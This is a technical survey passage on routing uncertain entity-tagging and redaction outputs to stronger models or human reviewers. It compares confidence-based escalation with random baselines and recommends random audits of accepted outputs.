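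To set the thresholds, Zhang and Gao ran GPT-3.5 on every stretch of the validation data, grouped the results by the tagger's uncertainty, and found the level above which GPT-3.5 had a higher F1 than the tagger. This method is close to the cost rule with a review cost of zero, since it escalates wherever p is greater than r, so it escalates too much when calls are expensive. On WNUT-17 the thresholds were low, at 0.3 for entropy and 0.1 for the other scores, which helps explain why so much text went to GPT-3.5.

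On CoNLL-2003, the dropout version escalated 0.44% of cases and raised F1 from 92.7 to 94.2. The 0.44% is most likely a share of all the stretches of text that the tagger scores, since a share of the entities would be too small to explain the gain. The test set has about 5,600 entities, and 0.44% of those is 25. Correcting one entity raises F1 by at most about 0.018 points, so correcting all 25 would add less than half a point, not 1.5. The tagger scores roughly 165,000 stretches in the test set, and 0.44% of those is about 720, enough to account for the gain.

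An example in the paper supports this reading. The tagger marked the username "stephenjeske" as O with an uncertainty of 0.8, and GPT-3.5 correctly changed it to a person, so LinkNER also escalates stretches that the tagger did not mark as entities. A 20-word post has 74 stretches of up to four words. Escalating 13.8% of these would mean about ten questions to GPT-3.5 per post, and escalating 85.1% would mean about 63.

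The share sent can also change sharply when the text changes. Zhang and Gao applied the CoNLL-2003 thresholds unchanged to altered versions of its test set and to Wikipedia text:

| Test text | Evidential: share sent | Dropout: share sent |
|---|---|---|
| Original news | 2.8% | 0.44% |
| Names with typing errors | 12.9% | 0.95% |
| Names replaced with unfamiliar ones | 21.2% | 0.35% |
| Wikipedia | 19.8% | 0.66% |

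After the names in the news changed, the evidential score would have sent a review team more than seven times as much work as it did on the original news. With dropout, the workload fell slightly, even though the tagger's F1 had dropped from 92.7 to 69.5. GPT-3.5 then recovered 2.5 points for the dropout version and 4.3 for the evidential one. A fixed threshold can therefore send too much for review with one score and accept too many errors with another, so an operator should monitor both the share sent and the accuracy of what remains.

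Removing the examples and type descriptions from the prompt lowered F1 on most datasets but raised it from 73.0 to 78.0 on WNUT-17. LinkNER does not compare its results with those from sending the same number of stretches chosen at random, so they do not show how much of the gain came from the uncertainty scores.

### Why random escalation is the baseline

If the stronger model is better on average, sending it any part of the text should improve the results. Suppose a small model is right 80% of the time and a large one 90%. Sending a random half of the inputs to the large model gives 85% accuracy, so an uncertainty score helps only if using it to choose which half to send gives more than 85%.

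Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a formula for this extra accuracy, averaged over every possible escalated share from 0% to 100%:

gain = a(1 − a)(AUROC_small − ½) − b(1 − b)(AUROC_large − ½)

Here a and b are the accuracies of the small and large models. AUROC_small measures how well the small model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC_large measures how well the same confidence predicts whether the large model will be right.

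With accuracies of 0.8 and 0.9 and an AUROC_small of 0.8, the first term is 0.16 × 0.3 = 0.048. If the small model's confidence is unrelated to the large model's errors, AUROC_large is 0.5 and the average gain is 4.8 percentage points. If both models tend to make errors on the same inputs and AUROC_large is also 0.8, the second term is 0.09 × 0.3 = 0.027 and the gain falls to 2.1 points. A score that ranks the tagger's errors well can therefore be a poor guide to escalation.

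The formula compares equal shares of inputs, which may require different amounts of computation. If uncertain documents are longer, for example, a fair random baseline has to use the same amount of computation. The formula applies to accuracy, not F1, but the reasoning about shared errors applies to both.

### GLiNER's abstention and routing results

Chaganti tested abstention and escalation with GLiNER on the same three datasets used in the ranking tests. For abstention, Chaganti chose a confidence threshold on one part of each dataset and applied it to the rest. Averaged over 40 random splits, most F1 gains were between 0.01 and 0.06. The medium model was the exception, gaining 0.133 on WNUT-17 and 0.143 on the long news articles.

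A poor tagger can gain so much from abstention because of how F1 is calculated. F1 is twice the number of correct entities divided by the sum of predicted and real entities. Dropping an entity that has a chance q of being right lowers the numerator by 2q on average and the denominator by 1, so F1 rises if q is below half its current value. The medium model started at 0.452 on WNUT-17, so dropping any entity with less than about a 23% chance of being right would help. It apparently produced many such entities, since abstention raised its F1 to 0.585, slightly below the 0.601 that the large model achieved without abstention.

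The threshold that maximises F1 can be very different from the one that minimises cost. At an F1 of 0.585, the F1-maximising threshold keeps entities with up to a 71% chance of being wrong, whereas the cost rule in the earlier example sends any entity with more than a 7% chance to a reviewer. F1 also counts a withheld entity as missed, so these gains don't include any corrections a reviewer might make.

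For escalation, Chaganti ran the small GLiNER model on every document and sent the least confident documents to the large one, with both models on the same computer. These are the F1 scores when half the documents went to the large model:

| Dataset | Small model only | Half at random | Half by confidence | Large model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 0.685 | 0.703 | 0.718 | 0.720 |
| WNUT-17 | 0.545 | 0.573 | 0.575 | 0.601 |
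| Long news articles | 0.517 | 0.569 | 0.592 | 0.619 |

The estimated advantage over random routing was 0.016 on CoNLL-2003 (95% interval −0.003 to 0.035), 0.004 on WNUT-17 (−0.014 to 0.024) and 0.021 on the long articles (0.001 to 0.044). It was statistically significant only on the long articles, and barely so. On those articles, random routing alone raised F1 by about 0.05, so most of the improvement came from using a better model on half the text.

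Escalating by confidence looks more promising on CoNLL-2003 than its interval alone would indicate. Sending the least confident 42% of documents to the large model was enough to get 95% of its full advantage, whereas WNUT-17 required 60% and the long articles 88%. However, the test had only 300 sentences, too few to establish a small benefit.

The small GLiNER model's confidence separated correct from incorrect entities with an AUROC of about 0.8, but it added little when used to decide which articles to escalate. One likely reason is that the two models belong to the same family and tend to make errors on the same text. Another likely reason is that a long article can contain both easy and doubtful entities, and a single score for the whole article doesn't distinguish them.

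### Sending an entity, a sentence or a document

Asking the stronger model about one entity takes little compute and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. But if the model can only choose a type, as in LinkNER, it cannot extend "New York" to "New York City". *ReFineG* (2025) also works at the entity level, sending entities with a mean token entropy above 0.8 to a language model that can process the accompanying image. An entity the tagger missed never reaches the reviewer unless the operator also scores the tokens marked O.

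Sending a whole sentence allows the reviewer to correct boundaries and add missed names. Wang (2026), in *Using an LLM to Tackle Difficult Cases in NER for Nepali Tweets*, sent a tweet to Gemma 4, an open language model, if the tagger gave any of its tokens a probability below 90%. This selected 214 of 2,299 tweets, or 9%, but those tweets contained 26% of the entities. The F1 scores were:

| Tweets | Tagger | Language model |
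|---|---|---|
| 2,085 accepted | 87.0 | 77.2 |
| 214 escalated | 63.2 | 65.0 |
| All | 80.8 | 74.1 |

Combining the two models raised F1 from 80.8 to 81.8. Choosing which tweets to send to the language model was essential, because that model was worse overall. Sending it a random 9% of the tweets would probably have lowered F1 by about half a point.

The gain may be overstated. Wang compared 16 prompt configurations on the escalated test tweets and used the best one. The combined result also used runs on only those tweets, where the language model's F1 was 67.7. When the model processed the whole test set, its F1 on the same tweets was 65.0. Wang could not explain the difference, given that each tweet was sent as a separate request. With no examples in the prompt, the language model's F1 on the escalated tweets was about 58, so escalating them would have given worse results than leaving them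 to the tagger.

A stronger model that relabels a whole sentence can also spoil entities that the tagger got right. An operator can reduce this risk by sending the whole sentence for context but accepting changes only near the doubtful words. An operator should probably also split a long document into passages before escalating it. *Redact or Keep?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small language model, given whole tutoring dialogues to search, found 54% of the personal data in dialogues of under 2,000 characters but only 11% of the personal data in those of 20,000 or more.

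### Errors that both models make

An escalation score should ideally predict whether the stronger model will correct the weaker model's output, not just whether that output is wrong. One way to build such a score is to run both models on labelled text and train a predictor to output 1 if only the stronger model is right, −1 if only the weaker one is, and 0 otherwise.

Bouchard tested this with eight language models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The predictor used numerical representations of the question and answer. Training it on the difference instead of the first model's correctness increased the cascade's advantage over the best affordable single model by 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points on four benchmarks. The advantage was unchanged on the fifth.

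Two models were usually enough for a cascade. Across all the scores, two-model cascades beat the best single model by 2.1 to 8.2 points. Allowing more than two models did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points. In simulations, a third model helped on four benchmarks when the confidence scores reflected only the current model's correctness, but not when they also reflected difficulty that the models shared. These were not tagging tasks, but the results suggest that an operator should look for a second model with different strengths before adding a third.

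Wang gives an example of how the tagger and the language model differ in their strengths. Some of the Nepali tweets include words in Latin script, and these made up 11.4% of the entities the tagger missed in the escalated tweets, compared with 8.0% of those the language model missed. Changing the model won't always help, however. A sentence as ambiguous as "Paris signed with Ajax" needs to be sent with its surrounding text.

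### Escalation in redaction

Redaction systems released in 2026 often use a stronger model to review a tagger's output, but many choose what to send by entity type or send everything. *An Agentic Workflow for Detecting Personally Identifiable Information in Crash Narratives* (2026) sends only home addresses and alphanumeric identifiers, the two most ambiguous types, to a local language model. The model labels each one "keep", "drop" or "uncertain", and the operator decides whether to redact the uncertain ones.

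Zhang and colleagues combine two taggers so that a name is missed only if both overlook it, then have a language model decide whether to redact each candidate. This review matters in mathematics lessons, where "Riemann" might be a student or part of "Riemann sums". With the largest language model as reviewer, F1 averaged over two tutoring platforms rose from 0.875 to 0.958. They also describe sending low-confidence decisions to a person, but leave studying such policies to future work.

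Their results on deliberately ambiguous dialogues show why F1 alone cannot settle whether a review is worthwhile. On one platform, the better single tagger had a precision of 0.41 and a recall of 0.97, while the full system with its largest reviewer had 0.90 and 0.89. For every 100 real names, this means:

| | Names left visible | Needless redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tagger alone | 3 | 140 |
| Full system with reviewer | 11 | 10 |

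The full system prevents about 130 needless redactions but exposes about seven more names. It is the better choice only if exposing a name is less than about 18 times as bad as a needless redaction. With the earlier values of 20 and 2, exposure is 10 times as bad, so the full system would be clearly better. If exposure were 50 times as bad, the operator would do better to keep the tagger's output.

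### Confident errors and random audits

A threshold on uncertainty cannot catch an error whose uncertainty is zero. *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data* (2025) describes this problem for language models whose repeated samples all give the same wrong answer. A threshold can also miss errors that have some uncertainty. In Wang's Nepali tweets, if precision and recall were roughly equal, the tagger missed or mislabelled about 145 entities in the escalated tweets and about 145 in the accepted ones, where every token had a probability of at least 90%.

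An independent check can help, but only if it covers the errors that the tagger makes. Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026), in *Morpheus*, tested a redaction system on 500 synthetic Greek hospital notes. It removed 96.6% of the identifiers and left 271, mostly parts of hospital names and addresses, but no patient's full name remained. A separate guard then scanned the outgoing text for anything that needed human review and flagged only two of the 271.

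The guard searched for patterns such as telephone numbers and postcodes, and only seven of the remaining identifiers were of a kind it covered. It missed three street addresses because it used the main system's address rule, which did not include the heading they appeared under. Rorris and colleagues had not given the guard the main system's list of hospitals because they expected a check with the same list to fail on the same names.

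An operator can estimate how many errors got past both the score and a second check by auditing a random sample of accepted outputs, whatever their scores. Somebody labels the sampled text without seeing the tagger's answer. Suppose a tagger produces 10,000 outputs in a week, and reviewers check the 1,000 most uncertain and find 250 errors. An audit of 180 of the other 9,000, or one in 50, finds four more. Multiplying by 50 gives an estimated 200 errors among the accepted outputs, so reviewing the most uncertain outputs caught about 250 of 450 errors.

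The estimate is rough because four errors in 180 outputs are compatible with anything from about 50 to 500 errors among the accepted outputs, even if errors are independent. An audit with no errors in 300 outputs would suggest an error rate below about 1%. Results from several weeks can be combined if the tagger and the text have not changed much.

Audits should sample whole documents where possible, because errors cluster within them, as *TIDE 2.0* (2026) points out for redacting clinical notes. Reading the full document also reveals names the tagger missed, which can't be found by checking only the entities it predicted.

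Reviewers should check some outputs at random, even if uncertainty determines the rest. The formula in *Counting Under Disagreement* gives a text almost no chance of review when f is close to 0 or 1, and it understates the likely error when the model is confidently wrong. An operator might use nine tenths of the reviewers' time on the most doubtful outputs and one tenth on a random sample of the others. The random sample also supplies confident examples for recalibration. A correction fitted only to escalated outputs would use no data from the range of scores that the operator accepts automatically.
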